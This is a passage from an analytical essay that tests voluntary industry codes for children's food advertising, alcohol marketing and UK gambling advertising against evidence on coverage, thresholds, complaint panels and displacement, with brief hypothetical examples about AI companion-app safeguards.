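The companies also have a large say in what counts as healthy enough to advertise. At first each one wrote its own criteria. In 2011, the same year four federal agencies proposed nutrition guidelines for food marketing to children, the companies agreed on common criteria, which took effect at the end of 2013. They tightened them in 2020 and again in 2025, when the sodium limit for cereals fell by a fifth. The participants had to agree to these later changes too, according to the programme's own annual report, *Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative Annual Report 2024* (Range and Fentonmiller, 2025).

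BBB National Programs monitors the companies, and can expel one that repeatedly breaks its pledge and refer it to the Federal Trade Commission. But a company can leave or not join. Kellogg belonged to CFBAI until late 2023, when the company split in two. The snack business, Kellanova, joined, but the cereal business, WK Kellogg, was not a participant in 2024 and was still advertising on children's television.

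### Companies kept their pledges

The advocacy group Children Now commissioned the first independent evaluation, *The Impact of Industry Self-Regulation on the Nutritional Quality of Foods Advertised* (Kunkel, McKinley and Wright, 2009). It covered 139 children's programmes recorded on seven networks in early 2009, which contained 534 food advertisements. Participating companies had placed 381 of these, and all 381 met the advertiser's own criteria.

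The researchers then applied a US health department scale for parents, which sorts foods into "Go", "Slow" and "Whoa". Whoa foods, such as sweets, fries and regular soda, are for special occasions. They made up 68.5% of the participants' advertisements, down from 78.7% in 2005. Among companies outside the programme, the share fell further, from 98.7% to 82.9%, so something other than the pledges may have caused much of the improvement.

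Six years later, *Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer, 2015) compared 625 food advertisements from 2007 with 354 from 2013. Participants had again kept every pledge, yet Whoa foods made up 79.4% of food advertisements in 2007 and 80.5% in 2013. Companies outside the programme placed about 30% of the 2013 advertisements, according to Medical Xpress' *Food industry achieved only baby steps to improve nutritional quality of foods* (2015). Two of these companies, the pizza chain Chuck E. Cheese and the confectioner Topps, placed nearly a quarter.

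Some progress doesn't show in the percentages. Whoa advertisements fell from about 6.7 an hour in the 2007 sample, which covered 73.5 hours of programmes, to 5.2 an hour in the 2013 sample, which covered 55 hours. CFBAI's director, Elaine Kolish, told WGBH's *Promises, Promises* (2015) that the foods in the advertisements were "healthier than ever". That could also be true, because a cereal with 12 grams of sugar a serving instead of 15 is healthier but may still be a Whoa food.

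Two studies of other outcomes found more favourable results. *Does industry self‐regulation work to protect consumers?* (Avery, Brown and Mathios, 2022) estimated the calories, sugar, sodium and fibre in cereals that appeared in about 170 million advertisements between 2001 and 2013. It found that the cereals children saw advertised had become more nutritious. The study covered only cereal, though companies advertise cereal heavily to children.

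The other study, *Does industry self‐regulation restrict advertising?* (Avery, Cawley and colleagues, 2022), counted advertisements for sweets and sugary drinks in the programmes and time slots that children watched from 2003 to 2013. Children's exposure fell sharply, and the researchers found no sign that companies had moved the advertisements to programmes with a mixed audience. The decline came before CFBAI took effect, much of it while companies were negotiating the code. The researchers conclude that a voluntary agreement may bring some gains while companies and government are still negotiating, but a fall that precedes a code could also have other causes.

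Neither the 2009 nor the 2015 evaluation tested the common nutrition criteria, which were not yet in force. *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television* (Powell, Leider and colleagues, 2024) covered the years after the criteria took effect and judged foods by the limits on fat, sugar and sodium that the federal agencies had proposed in 2011. Of the participants' food and drink advertisements that children aged 6 to 11 saw on children's programmes, 94.6% were for products over at least one limit in 2013, compared with 51.0% in 2022. For other companies the share fell only from 89.8% to 79.3%, so the common criteria probably improved what participants advertised.

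Companies still chose which qualifying products to advertise. A 2023 evaluation by Jensen and colleagues, which Powell and colleagues cite, found that the yogurts, snacks and drinks on CFBAI's approved list improved after the 2020 revision, but the cereals and meals did not. Only 35% of the listed products were advertised on children's television, and those were less nutritious than the rest. Yogurts made up about half of the foods on the list but 2% of the participants' food advertisements that children saw. Cereals made up 13% of the list and 62% of the advertisements.

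### From 1,745 advertisements to 52

The programme's best evidence is the fall in the number of advertisements children see. Children aged 6 to 11 saw an average of 1,745 advertisements for food and restaurants on children's television programmes in 2013 and 52 in 2022, a fall of 97%. BBB National Programs' *Food Advertising to Children Has Changed. Good Policy Requires Recognizing That* credits the companies' commitments and says, "This didn’t happen because children stopped watching TV or digital media." It argues against a proposed federal ban.

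Range and Fentonmiller report that more than three-quarters of participants advertised to children in 2011, but fewer than a quarter did in 2024. Between 2023 and 2024 alone, participants' food advertisements aired about 73% fewer times on children's channels. A shrinking audience can't directly explain that fall, because the number of airings doesn't depend on how many children are watching. But it may explain why companies no longer thought the airtime was worth buying.

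The 97% figure, however, counts advertisements that children saw, so it depends on how much television they watched as well as how many advertisements aired. Powell and colleagues note that children aged 8 and under spent less than half as much time watching traditional television in 2020 as in 2013. Range and Fentonmiller reply that exposure fell faster than viewing. A more telling comparison is between companies that made the pledge and companies that did not but advertised on the same kind of programme. The table makes this comparison using figures that Powell and colleagues compiled from television ratings.

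| Food and restaurant advertisements seen per year, ages 6 to 11 | 2013 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's programmes, CFBAI companies | 1,293 | 555 | 27 |
| Children's programmes, other companies | 452 | 387 | 25 |
| All other programmes | 3,115 | 2,136 | 994 |
| Total | 4,860 | 3,077 | 1,046 |

(Rounding means that the 2018 column does not add up exactly.)

Between 2013 and 2018, exposure to CFBAI companies' advertisements on children's programmes fell by 57%, while exposure to other companies' advertisements there fell by only 14%. If exposure to the CFBAI companies' advertisements had also fallen by 14%, children would have seen about 1,107 of them in 2018 instead of 555. Something the participants did, probably including their pledges, made a difference. After 2018 the two groups' figures fell by almost the same amount, 95% and 94%. Most of that later drop must have a cause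 that affected both groups, most likely the loss of viewers. The comparison is rough, because the programme may also have influenced companies that never joined.

For a while, some companies outside CFBAI increased their advertising. Across all programmes, children aged 6 to 11 saw 788 advertisements from non-participating fast-food chains in 2013 and 865 in 2015. UConn Rudd Center's *FACTS 2017 Conclusions* (2017) also found that children's exposure to advertising by non-participating companies rose significantly.

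The table also shows that the 52 advertisements are a small share of the total. In 2022, 95% of the food advertisements that these children saw on television came during programmes that were not children's programmes. Powell and colleagues defined a children's programme by the older 35% threshold, but even a 20% threshold, well below CFBAI's present 30%, would have left out about 82% of the advertisements. Across all programmes, 68.4% of the food and drink advertisements that children saw were for products over at least one of the federal agencies' limits.

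Range and Fentonmiller say CFBAI is not intended to address advertising on prime-time shows or sporting events with mostly adult audiences. They report that in 2024, 99.4% of participants' television spots either featured a food that met the criteria or appeared on a programme where children were less than 30% of the audience. Readers can easily get the impression from this figure that CFBAI does address such advertising, but a soda advertisement during a football match would count towards the 99.4%.

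### The move to digital media

Television is also a shrinking part of what children watch. In 2021, American children aged 8 to 12 spent about five and a half hours a day on screens for entertainment, but only an hour and eleven minutes of that watching television on a television set.

The evidence about advertising in the remaining hours is thinner and harder to compare. In *Estimating Young Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Marketing on Mobile Devices*, Kenney, Mozaffarian and colleagues (2024) studied 75 children aged 2 to 11 in Massachusetts over five days. Range and Fentonmiller cite the results in the programme's favour. The median child saw no food advertisements, and only a fifth saw more than one instance of food marketing a day. YouTube was the only platform with a median above zero. Range and Fentonmiller also cite a 2025 study that found no food advertisements on YouTube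 Kids.

Yet FoodNavigator's *Food companies further limit advertising to children across digital media* (2026) reports research in which two-thirds of children saw branded content for sweets, fast food and other unhealthy products on YouTube. Both findings can be right, because a child may see no paid advertisement but watch a popular video in which someone unwraps a chocolate bar. CFBAI's rules cover that video only if the chocolate company paid for or encouraged the appearance.

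A Canadian study, *Child and adolescent exposure to unhealthy food marketing across digital platforms*, puts exposure higher, at about two instances of food marketing every 30 minutes for children aged 6 to 11. That average is a poor guide to a typical child's exposure, because about half of the young people in the study saw no food marketing, and two participants accounted for every instance on Pinterest, nearly a quarter of the total.

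CFBAI revised its rules in January 2026 to name streaming services, podcasts, video sites and gaming platforms. BBB National Programs' *Notes on Updates to CFBAI’s Core Principles, 8th Edition* (2026) describes this as a clarification, since the pledges already applied there. Companies also promise to use tools that keep advertisements for unhealthier foods away from users under 13, where such tools are "available and appropriate". The code still depends on platforms knowing who is a child. If a platform uses valid age verification to keep out under-13s, the code presumes that advertisements there are not child-directed, so it gives little protection to a child who gets past the check.

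### Laws with different coverage

A law can bind companies that would never join a voluntary programme, but it can still cover too little, as happened in Quebec, Chile and the UK.

| Law | What it restricts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec, since 1980 | Commercial advertising of almost any product, if directed at children under 13 | Advertisements aimed at adults or families that children also see; packaging and shop displays |
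| Chile, from June 2016 | Advertising of foods high in calories, sugar, saturated fat or sodium, if it uses techniques aimed at children or appears where more than 20% of the audience is under 14 | Advertisements without those techniques in general-audience programmes |
| Chile, from June 2018 | On television, all advertising of those foods between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. | Late-evening advertisements without techniques aimed at children |
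| UK, from January 2026 | Advertising of less healthy food and drink on television before 9 p.m. and in paid online advertisements at any hour | Small and medium-sized companies; brand advertisements that show no identifiable less healthy product; audio, posters and companies' own social media posts |

Quebec's law covers far more products than CFBAI, including toys, but it too depends on whether an advertisement is aimed at children. *Strengthening Global Legislative Actions to Protect Children from the Harmful Impacts* identifies that focus on "child-directed" marketing as a weakness even in laws that apply to all media. Children also see advertisements aimed at adults, such as a burger advertisement during a hockey match.

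Chile tried both approaches. *An evaluation of Chile's Law of Food Labeling and Advertising* describes the country's first rule as similar to CFBAI's but with a stricter audience threshold. According to *Designing legislative responses to restrict children's exposure to unhealthy food*, the government then added the daytime and evening ban because the child-directed rule had only a limited effect on broadcasting.

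*Restricting child-directed ads is effective, but adding a time-based ban is better* evaluated the two stages. Companies did not respond to the ban by moving their advertisements to late at night, which matters because Chilean children watched most of their television between 8 p.m. and 11 p.m. Exposure to the advertisements dropped most during programmes that attracted children, but the audience for those programmes was shrinking in Chile too. The evidence favours a rule based on the time of day, but it doesn't show exactly how much of the drop the rule caused.

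The UK rule applies regardless of whom an advertisement is aimed at, but it has gaps that depend on who is advertising and what the advertisement shows. A large burger chain cannot show a less healthy burger in a television advertisement at 7 p.m., but it can show its name and logo, which many children will associate with the burger. It can also show the burger itself on a poster outside the cinema. The restrictions have been in force for less than a year, too short a time to judge how far companies will switch to brand advertising and posters.

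### How to apply the coverage test

The same test works for any code or law.

1. Decide whom the rule should protect and from what, without borrowing the rule's own terms. "Food advertisements that children see" is a better starting point than "child-directed advertising", because the second phrase already leaves out the talent show.

2. List every route by which the material reaches those people, including companies that haven't signed, and estimate how much arrives by each. Treat a route that nobody has measured as unknown, and don't count it as zero. Look at different groups separately, since an average can hide a large difference. In 2022, Black children aged 6 to 11 saw 72% more food advertisements on American television than White children did.

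3. Calculate the share that the rule covers. For a voluntary code, this is the share arriving through the channels it covers, multiplied by the share of that material which comes from companies that signed. For CFBAI on television in 2013, it was 36% × 74%, or about 27%. Even if the companies had removed every one of those advertisements, children would still have seen the other 73%.

4. Check what the rule still allows within that share. CFBAI companies could go on advertising any food that met their criteria, so even full compliance would have removed less than 27%.

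5. Repeat the count later and look at the total as well as the share. By 2022 the share that CFBAI covered had fallen to 5% × 52%, or 2.6%. A falling share is good news if companies have stopped advertising in the places covered, and bad news if children have merely gone elsewhere. To tell how much the rule contributed, compare the change with what happened among companies or channels outside it.

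For a companion safeguard, we could count hours of conversation. Suppose Wren and several rivals sign a code that bars users under 18 from open-ended chat. Before it takes effect, teenagers spend 100,000 hours a week in such chats. Of those, 60,000 are on general assistants and small apps whose makers haven't signed. Another 25,000 are on the signatories' apps, from accounts with false adult birthdates that the companies accept. The code reaches the remaining 15,000 hours, or 15%. Wren and the other signatories could block every account they know belongs to a teenager and truthfully report full compliance, and the other 85% of the hours would be unaffected.

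## Check the thresholds and who judges complaints: alcohol marketing

The second test of a code is who sets its thresholds and who judges complaints. Even a code that covers nearly everything may change little if companies choose the thresholds and appoint the judges. American alcohol marketing is a useful case because the industry has published both a numerical limit and a record of its rulings.

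Three trade associations write the main US codes: the Beer Institute, the Wine Institute and the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS). Their placement rules cover who is likely to see an advertisement, and their content rules cover what it may show. The US drinking age is 21, so "underage" here includes people aged 18 to 20.

### A limit taken from the census

The alcohol industry's codes allow companies to advertise where at least 73.8% of the expected audience is 21 or over, so up to 26.2% may be underage. *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry* (2014), the Federal Trade Commission's fourth review of the codes, reports that the industry raised the minimum from 50% to 70% in 2004. The minimum rose to 71.6% in 2011, after the 2010 census.

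The current 73.8% figure comes from the 2020 census, according to DISCUS's *Distillers Adopt 73.8% 21+ Demographic Placement Standard*. Winemakers made the same change, according to the Wine Institute's *Ad Code Updated to Reflect Census Data*. Brewers moved to 73.6% in July 2022 and then to 73.8%, as reported in Brewbound's *BI Updates Advertising Code, Including Social Media Content Compliance Language*.

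The limit is therefore the adult share of the US population, so the rule excludes only audiences younger than the country as a whole. It tightens as the population ages, even without new evidence about how advertising affects teenagers. The changes are also small. The FTC estimated that the 2011 increase would have forced companies to move about 1.7% of their advertisements.

Like the threshold in the children's food code, this one doesn't depend on the size of the audience. A brewer can advertise during a football match with 10 million viewers, 2.6 million (26%) of them underage, but not on a music channel with 100,000 viewers, 60,000 of them underage. Before the latest change, the match could have had 2.8 million underage viewers (28%).

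How strict a percentage limit is also depends on which ages the audience data cover. Television data start at age two, but magazine data often start at 12. Only about 15% of the US population aged 12 and over is underage (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2017, *Industry Self-regulation of alcohol marketing*). A magazine can therefore comply even if 26% of its measured readership is underage, a much higher share than in the population. If the data start at 18, only about 5% of the population they cover is underage.

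Noel and colleagues recommend lowering the limit to 15% or 5% to match the data. *Striking a Balance* worked out how advertisers could rearrange their schedules to meet a 15% cap. That cap would rule out advertising during the football match above, but not during one with 14% underage viewers, where an advertisement would still reach 1.4 million underage people.

### Why compliance and exposure can rise together

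Noel and colleagues reviewed 96 publications, 57 of which had data on exposure. They found that young people's exposure to alcohol advertising had increased over time while companies' compliance with the thresholds had improved.

An invented example shows how compliance and underage exposure can both rise. In the first year, companies place 1,000 advertisements, each with an audience of a million. In 900 cases the audience is 20% underage, and in the other 100 it is 35%, which breaks the rule. Underage viewers see the advertisements 215 million times. The next year, companies place 1,500 advertisements with audiences of the same size, all 20% underage. Compliance rises from 90% to 100%, but underage viewers see the advertisements 300 million times, about 40% more than the year before.

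The review doesn't show how often this happened. It covers studies from different countries and media without pooling their results, and it predates much of the recent fall in children's television viewing. It is better evidence that a threshold can fail to limit exposure than that exposure is still rising.

The industry's best evidence comes from the FTC, which required 14 large companies to provide audience data for the first half of 2011. The companies met the 70% standard then in force in 93.1% of placements. Across all their advertisements, people under 21 made up 14.6% of the audience but 28.4% of the population, so on average each saw fewer than half as many alcohol advertisements as an adult did. But that average includes toddlers, and one study in the 2017 review found that British children aged 10 to 15 were 11% more likely to be exposed to alcohol advertising than adults of 25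 and over.

### What "primarily appeal" means

The content rules set no numerical threshold, so compliance depends on their wording. DISCUS's *Code of Responsible Practices for Beverage Alcohol Advertising and Marketing* (2025) prohibits advertisements that "primarily appeal" to people under 21, meaning those with "special attractiveness" to that age group beyond their general attractiveness to adults.

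This standard is also relative. An advertisement that 80% of teenagers and 80% of adults like passes, while one that 40% of teenagers and 20% of adults like arguably fails, even though it attracts half as many teenagers. Noel and colleagues argue that companies can easily use the word "primarily" to justify material that attracts young people without being overtly aimed at them.

The wording helps explain a result in a second review, Noel and Babor's *Does industry self-regulation protect young people from exposure to alcohol marketing?* In five European countries, campaigners filed 47 complaints about advertisements that panels of young people had already judged attractive to their age group, and the advertising committees upheld five. Some committees may have been biased, but they may also have been answering a different question from the panels. Teenagers can say whether an advertisement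 attracts them, but not whether it attracts them more than it attracts adults. To find that out, researchers would need to show it to both groups and compare their ratings.

Independent raters disagree too. In the 2017 review, one study found breaches in 52% of Australian magazine advertisements and another found them in 4.2%. Three studies of American magazines found breaches in 0% to 4% of advertisements, while a study of American television found them in 35% to 74%, depending on the method. Of the 19 studies that tested advertisements against a code, 15 concluded that self-regulation was ineffective and none concluded that it was effective. But five of the 19 used advertisements chosen because they seemed to break the rules, so their results don't show how common breaches are.

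### Who hears the complaints

Noel and Babor collected the outcomes of complaints from several countries.

| Complaints | Who judged them | Upheld, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2004–2005, on advertisements that experts had found in breach | Advertising standards board | 0 of 14 |
| Australia, 2010–2012 | Industry scheme's panel | 42 of 157 |
| Australia, 2012–2013 | Board run by health organisations | 136 of 200 |
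| US beer, 2006–2014 | Beer Institute's review board | 1 of 14 |
| US spirits, 2008–2015 | DISCUS's review board | 27 of 40 |
| Denmark, 2000–2005, from an alcohol policy group | Danish complaints system | 37 of 59 |

The boards in the two later Australian rows heard different complaints, so the gap between their figures may not mean that an independent board is far tougher. The health organisations' board also has its own point of view, because many of its 122 members work in public health or addiction treatment. The 14 rejected complaints are better evidence, because experts had examined those advertisements beforehand. The Danish figures show that a complaints system can often rule in favour of outside critics.

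The American boards differ in how close they are to the industry. DISCUS draws its board from its own directors or people they designate. The beer board has three members from outside brewing, although Noel and Babor say all three appeared to have conflicts of interest. The beer board judges advertisements from the perspective of "the reasonable adult consumer", according to the Beer Institute's *Code Compliance Review Board*. That standard is poorly suited to deciding what appeals to a 16-year-old. In 2023, the board ruled two to one for the brewer in a case about whether an influencer's followers were too young, according to Brewbound's *Beer Institute Code Compliance Board Rules Bud Light Ad Not in Violation*.

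The Marin Institute, a campaign group, examined 78 complaints to DISCUS from 2004 to 2007. Advertisements from companies without a seat on the board were three times as likely to be found in breach as those from companies with one. Complaints from within the industry were 12.7 times as likely to succeed as those from outside it. The FTC later found a similar gap for 2009 to 2012, when the board found violations in three of eight cases against members and ten of twelve against non-members.

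A biased board would produce this pattern, but it has other possible causes. Members get training in the code and may catch more problems before publication. Rival companies employ lawyers who know which complaints will succeed. Distinguishing bias from these differences would require independent judgements of the same cases.

The spirits board can rule firmly against a member. In August 2025 someone complained about a web series by Barstool Sports, a media company, in which drunken participants appeared with cans of High Noon, a vodka drink made by Gallo. Gallo replied that it had neither paid for the appearances nor known about them. DISCUS's *High Noon Vodka Seltzer and New Amsterdam Pink Whitney promotional materials* (2025) records that the board found a breach of all ten provisions cited. The board held that Gallo was responsible for preventing such videos because it had long sponsored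 Barstool.

Barstool removed the videos soon after Gallo heard of the complaint, but by then the series had hundreds of millions of views, according to the complainant. The board published its ruling in December and imposed no penalty. Noel and Babor found no case in any country of a company losing more than the advertisement over an admitted breach.

### The industry's reply

DISCUS members have complied with 100% of the board's decisions, according to DISCUS's *Distilled Spirits Council Issues New Edition of Code of Responsible Advertising*. This is an achievement for a body without legal powers, but the figure only measures what companies do after losing a case. It doesn't show how many advertisements break the code or how many valid complaints the board rejects.

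The industry can also point to the FTC, which in 2014 still supported self-regulation as a way to reduce the targeting of underage people, a narrower aim than reducing how much alcohol advertising they see. But the agency asked for improvements, such as closer attention to brands whose placements complied less than 90% of the time.

Saunders (2026), in *The Ad Code*, defends the brewers' system as independent and transparent, and says companies check audience data before placing an advertisement and audit it afterwards. The spirits code has similar checks. Since 2025 it has also let companies avoid a formal case if they fix the problem behind a complaint within three business days. The speed is welcome, but companies that do this stay anonymous, so nobody outside DISCUS can tell whether the same one keeps offending.

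### Did the codes delay legislation?

Some public health researchers argue that codes in Brazil, the UK and the US probably served to delay laws rather than protect health. Industry sources provide some evidence from the US for the theory that companies restrain themselves to pre-empt regulation. Saunders writes that self-regulation makes sense "to avoid unnecessary laws or rules". *DISCUS Issues Ad Complaint Report*, in the trade newsletter Beer Business Daily, says DISCUS first published its rulings to forestall intervention by Congress or the FTC.

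Evidence that the codes had this effect is much weaker. If a country has a code and no law, the code may have prevented one, or legislators may never have intended to pass one. To tell which, we would need a bill that was close to passing and lost support because of the code. In the US, constitutional protection of free speech may also explain the lack of a law. DISCUS says its code is stricter than any rule the government could impose under the First Amendment. A code may even help legislators defend a later law in court, because they can cite repeated breaches as evidence that voluntary rules failed.

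### Australia's code and France's law

Australia's voluntary Alcohol Beverages Advertising Code covers product names and packaging as well as advertisements. At the time of the 2017 review, separate industry bodies set the placement rules for television and billboards. As in the US, a panel often has to decide what an advertisement implies, such as whether a party scene links drinking with social success.

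France's Loi Évin, passed in 1991, instead lists what an alcohol advertisement may contain. According to Noel and colleagues, companies may use only the producer's name, the brand and related characteristics of the product. A party scene is not on the list, so there is less to interpret. Penalties include fines, removal of the advertising and, for repeat offenders, a ban on sales.

Companies also break the law. The European Forum for Responsible Drinking counted 249 advertisements that breached local rules in 15 European countries in 2006, and 103 of them breached France's Loi Évin. This doesn't necessarily mean that French advertising was worse, because a narrow list of what is allowed makes breaches easier to commit and to spot.

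The evidence that laws reduce harm is also less certain than the evidence against voluntary codes. Public Health Scotland's *Rapid review of evidence about alcohol marketing and advertising* (2025) concludes that voluntary self-regulation does not effectively reduce exposure, and that legal restrictions can reduce both exposure and drinking. But the evidence for legal restrictions comes from fewer and weaker studies, many of which can't rule out other causes. Advertisers also find gaps in laws, for instance through "alibi marketing", which uses a brand's familiar colours or shapes without its name.

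### Online, the threshold gives way to age data

The spirits code no longer applies the 73.8% minimum when a company uses a platform's tools to show an advertisement only to adults. In principle this is an improvement, because a well-targeted advertisement could reach almost no underage people, even on a site full of teenagers. But, like the children's food code, this exemption depends on platforms knowing their users' ages. If a company targets 10 million accounts registered to adults and 5% of them belong to teenagers who gave a false birthdate, the advertisement can reach 500,000 teenagers and still comply with the code.

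Drinks companies' websites generally ask visitors for a date of birth. *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing* (2023), a review of 14 articles, found such checks largely ineffective at keeping underage visitors out. The spirits code goes further for some targeted advertising, requiring data providers to check ages against a second source. Brewers revised their targeting rules in January 2026 (Beer Institute, 2026), too recently for anyone to have measured the effect.

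### How to test the numbers and the judges

1. Find out where each number came from and what would change it. A limit based on evidence of harm can tighten when the evidence does, but a limit copied from the census can't.

2. Convert percentages into people. Suppose a companion code allows romantic characters on any service where under-18s are at most 10% of users. An assistant with 100 million users, 8% of them under 18, could offer such characters to 8 million minors. A small app with 20,000 minors among its 50,000 users could not offer them at all.

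3. Ask how much companies had to change when the limit took effect. If they had to move only 1.7% of their advertisements, the limit mostly describes what they were already doing.

4. Give the vaguest rule to two separate groups of raters, including some of the people it is meant to protect. Noel and Babor cite research suggesting that a panel needs at least 15 members for reliable ratings. If the groups disagree widely, the verdict will depend on who sits on the panel.

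5. Check who appoints and pays the judges, then send them cases that independent experts have already found to be breaches. The share they uphold says more than the overall success rate, which also depends on how many weak complaints people make.

6. Estimate the chance that a breach leads to an adverse ruling, and compare the penalty with the gain. Of the 249 advertisements that broke the rules in Europe in 2006, 50 drew a complaint, and adjudicators upheld 15 complaints. That is about 6%. In the earlier game between Wren and Finch, where a company could gain $4 million by dropping its safeguard, a 6% chance of being caught would require a penalty of more than $66 million. The chance could be lower still for companions, because a user who enjoys being flattered has little reason to complain.

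## Check where the activity moves: gambling

Even impartial judges can rule only on what a code restricts, so a company can obey every rule and still do more of the same thing at another hour or in another format. The third test is therefore to measure the restricted activity everywhere, including where the code doesn't apply. British gambling is a useful case because researchers have counted advertisements both inside and outside the hours that a voluntary ban covers. Gambling companies, like companion companies, also run safeguards inside their products.

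### The whistle-to-whistle ban

The Gambling Act 2005 allowed betting and casino companies to advertise on British television. The industry's own code kept most of their commercials off the air between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m., but exempted sports programmes, where betting companies most wanted to advertise.

In August 2019 the Industry Group for Responsible Gambling, which writes the code, narrowed that exemption. Under the "whistle-to-whistle" ban, companies show no betting commercials from five minutes before a live sporting event until five minutes after it, including at half-time. The ban applies before 9 p.m. to every sport except horse and dog racing. Lottery and bingo commercials are still allowed. Highlights programmes and sports documentaries lost their exemption altogether.

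Under these terms, companies could still advertise earlier in the same broadcast, during horse racing or after 9 p.m. They could also spend the money on radio, social media, team sponsorship or the boards around the pitch, none of which the ban covers.

### Where the commercials went

*How did the ‘whistle-to-whistle’ ban affect gambling advertising on TV?* (McGrane, Pryce and colleagues, 2024) compared 468 live football broadcasts from autumn 2018 with 581 from the same months of 2019. It weighted the broadcasts to give both years a similar mix of channels, days and kick-off times, because advertising varies with all three.

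| Part of the broadcast | Gambling advertisements per match, 2018 | Change in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Build-up | 1.74 | +0.34 |
| Around kick-off | 0.45 | −0.39 |
| Half-time | 2.43 | −2.18 |
| After the match | 1.21 | −0.01 |
| Whole broadcast | 5.29 | −2.30 |

(The researchers estimated each row separately, so the parts don't add up exactly to the whole.)

Half-time advertisements fell by about 90%, and companies did not fill the gap with lottery and bingo commercials. Advertising rose during the build-up to the match, but this offset only about 13% of the fall around kick-off and at half-time. Across the whole broadcast, advertising fell by 43%, leaving about three advertisements per match.

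The same team then studied the rest of British television in *The association between the ‘whistle-to-whistle’ ban and the presence of gambling advertising* (2024). Matching didn't work well for such varied programmes, so they used ordinary regression, controlling for channel, day, time and programme length. Gambling advertisements fell by 2.9 per programme in live football and 0.8 in other live sport, but rose by about 2.5 in live horse racing, which was exempt from the ban.

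That rise looks like displacement, though McGrane and colleagues could not confirm the cause. Between the two autumns, live racing gained 303 advertisements, while other live sport, including football, lost 5,551. Even if every extra racing advertisement had moved from a restricted programme, these moves would account for only about 5% of the loss. Advertising in most other kinds of programme barely changed, so a general cut in television advertising probably doesn't explain the drop in sport.

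But the ban applied to only a small part of television. In autumn 2018, live sport other than horse racing carried under 4% of all gambling advertisements. That figure is rough, because the total includes lottery and bingo commercials and more than a third of the advertisements ran in programmes with no recorded genre. Live sport probably made up a larger share of the gambling advertisements people saw, because a popular football match reaches far more people than an afternoon repeat.

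The Betting and Gaming Council, which represents the industry, reported that the ban almost eliminated betting commercials during the restricted period and cut them by 78% across live sport. McGrane and colleagues found a similar fall within the restricted period, but a fall of only 43% across whole football broadcasts. The 78% and 43% figures don't directly contradict each other because they cover different sports. On television, at least, companies largely kept their promise and moved only a little of the advertising to other television slots. The evidence covers one autumn before the ban and one after, and doesn't show whether companies moved their money out of television.

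### Counting every logo

Since 2023, researchers at the University of Bristol have counted gambling "messages" on the opening weekend of each Premier League season. A message is any gambling logo or reference that reaches the audience through a company's marketing. The researchers monitor live matches, Sky Sports News, the radio station TalkSport, and the social media accounts of ten large brands.

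| Opening weekend | All messages | Messages in live matches | Average per live match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10,999 | 6,966 | 1,161 |
| 2024 | 29,145 | 23,690 | 3,948 |
| 2025 | 27,440 | 21,815 | 3,116 |
| 2026 | 15,571 | 11,205 | 1,601 |

The first row comes from the University of Bristol, and the next two come from *Gambling Marketing and the Premier League* (Rossi, Wheaton and colleagues, 2024; Rossi, Moradipour and colleagues, 2025). *Premier League shirt ban leaves gambling exposure largely intact* (Gallagher, 2026) gives the most recent count.

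In 2025, 13,262 of the match messages appeared during the whistle-to-whistle period, which shows that a viewer can see thousands of gambling logos during a match in which every company obeys the ban. The ban never applied to pitchside boards or shirts, and commercials made up only 3.2% of the messages in live matches, so Rossi and colleagues go too far in taking the count as proof that the ban is ineffective. The count also can't show that the ban pushed advertising onto the boards, because the series began four years after the ban and nobody made a comparable count in 2018.

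The counting method also affects the totals. For each camera shot, the researchers record the largest number of identical logos visible at once. Bet365 sponsored a short clip, shown between the programme and the advertising break, of a virtual stadium that often contained 128 of its logos. Clips of this kind supplied about a quarter of the match messages in 2025, or roughly 5,550. At 128 logos per showing, that is only about 43 showings across seven matches.

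Much of the decline in 2026 happened because there were fewer of these clips. Messages in live matches fell by almost half, but viewers might not have noticed much difference, because gambling marketing was still visible for nearly a fifth of the broadcast time, compared with 22% the year before.

The choice of matches also affects the total. On the same weekend in 2025, Liverpool against Bournemouth had 422 gambling messages and Wolves against Manchester City had 5,262. According to the BBC's *One match, over 5,000 gambling ads*, 91% of the Wolves match messages appeared during live play. A count of logos can't show how many people noticed them or bet because of them.

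On social media, viewers may not recognise an advertisement. Gambling brands publish "content marketing", which includes posts such as football jokes or polls, to attract attention without openly selling a bet. The Bristol researchers judged that 92% of 391 such posts in 2023 were not clearly identifiable as advertising, which would breach British advertising rules. The share was 74% of 305 posts in 2024 and 70% of 280 in 2025.

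Those are the researchers' judgements, not rulings by the Advertising Standards Authority, the advertising industry's regulator. The Authority could not have ruled on many of the advertisements anyway, because until September 2025 its remit excluded unpaid posts by brands registered in places such as Malta and Gibraltar, even if the brand held a British gambling licence. That loophole covered 371 of the 486 social media advertisements in the 2025 count.

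### From shirt fronts to sleeves

The Premier League's voluntary ban on gambling logos on the front of shirts took effect in the 2026–27 season, and researchers counted gambling messages before and after it. Shirt fronts had carried just under 10% of the messages in live matches in 2025. Gallagher reports that the Bristol team estimated that removing them contributed a 10.5% reduction in 2026, while messages on sleeves and training kit rose by 362%. That increase is so large partly because sleeves carried only 0.8% of the messages in live matches in 2025.

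Betting companies have moved their logos to sleeves and training kit, but their overall investment "has fallen sharply", according to Adam Lewis, an analyst at Ampere Analysis quoted in *Premier League shirt revenues rise as clubs replace betting money* (Brown, 2026). Clubs' income from shirt fronts still rose 8%, to £444 million, because financial and technology companies took the space. Clubs that can replace betting sponsors this easily have little reason to break the ban.

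More worryingly, ten of the twenty clubs now have deals with gambling companies that hold no British licence, up from six over the summer (Brown, 2026, *Premier League clubs face sponsorship hit from gambling clampdown*). Under football's own sponsorship code, clubs are supposed to deal only with licensed companies, and the government is preparing a law to require this. The increase coincided with the shirt-front ban, though clubs may have had other reasons to sign.

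The gambling industry argues that restricting licensed companies will drive gamblers to unlicensed ones, which offer fewer protections. Tupikova (2026), in *The BGC Puts £1bn on the Black Market*, reports the Betting and Gaming Council's warning that unlicensed bookmakers could take £1 billion in Premier League bets a season, and calls the number "arguable". This could happen, but like any other claim of displacement, it needs to be supported by a count of unlicensed betting before and after a restriction.

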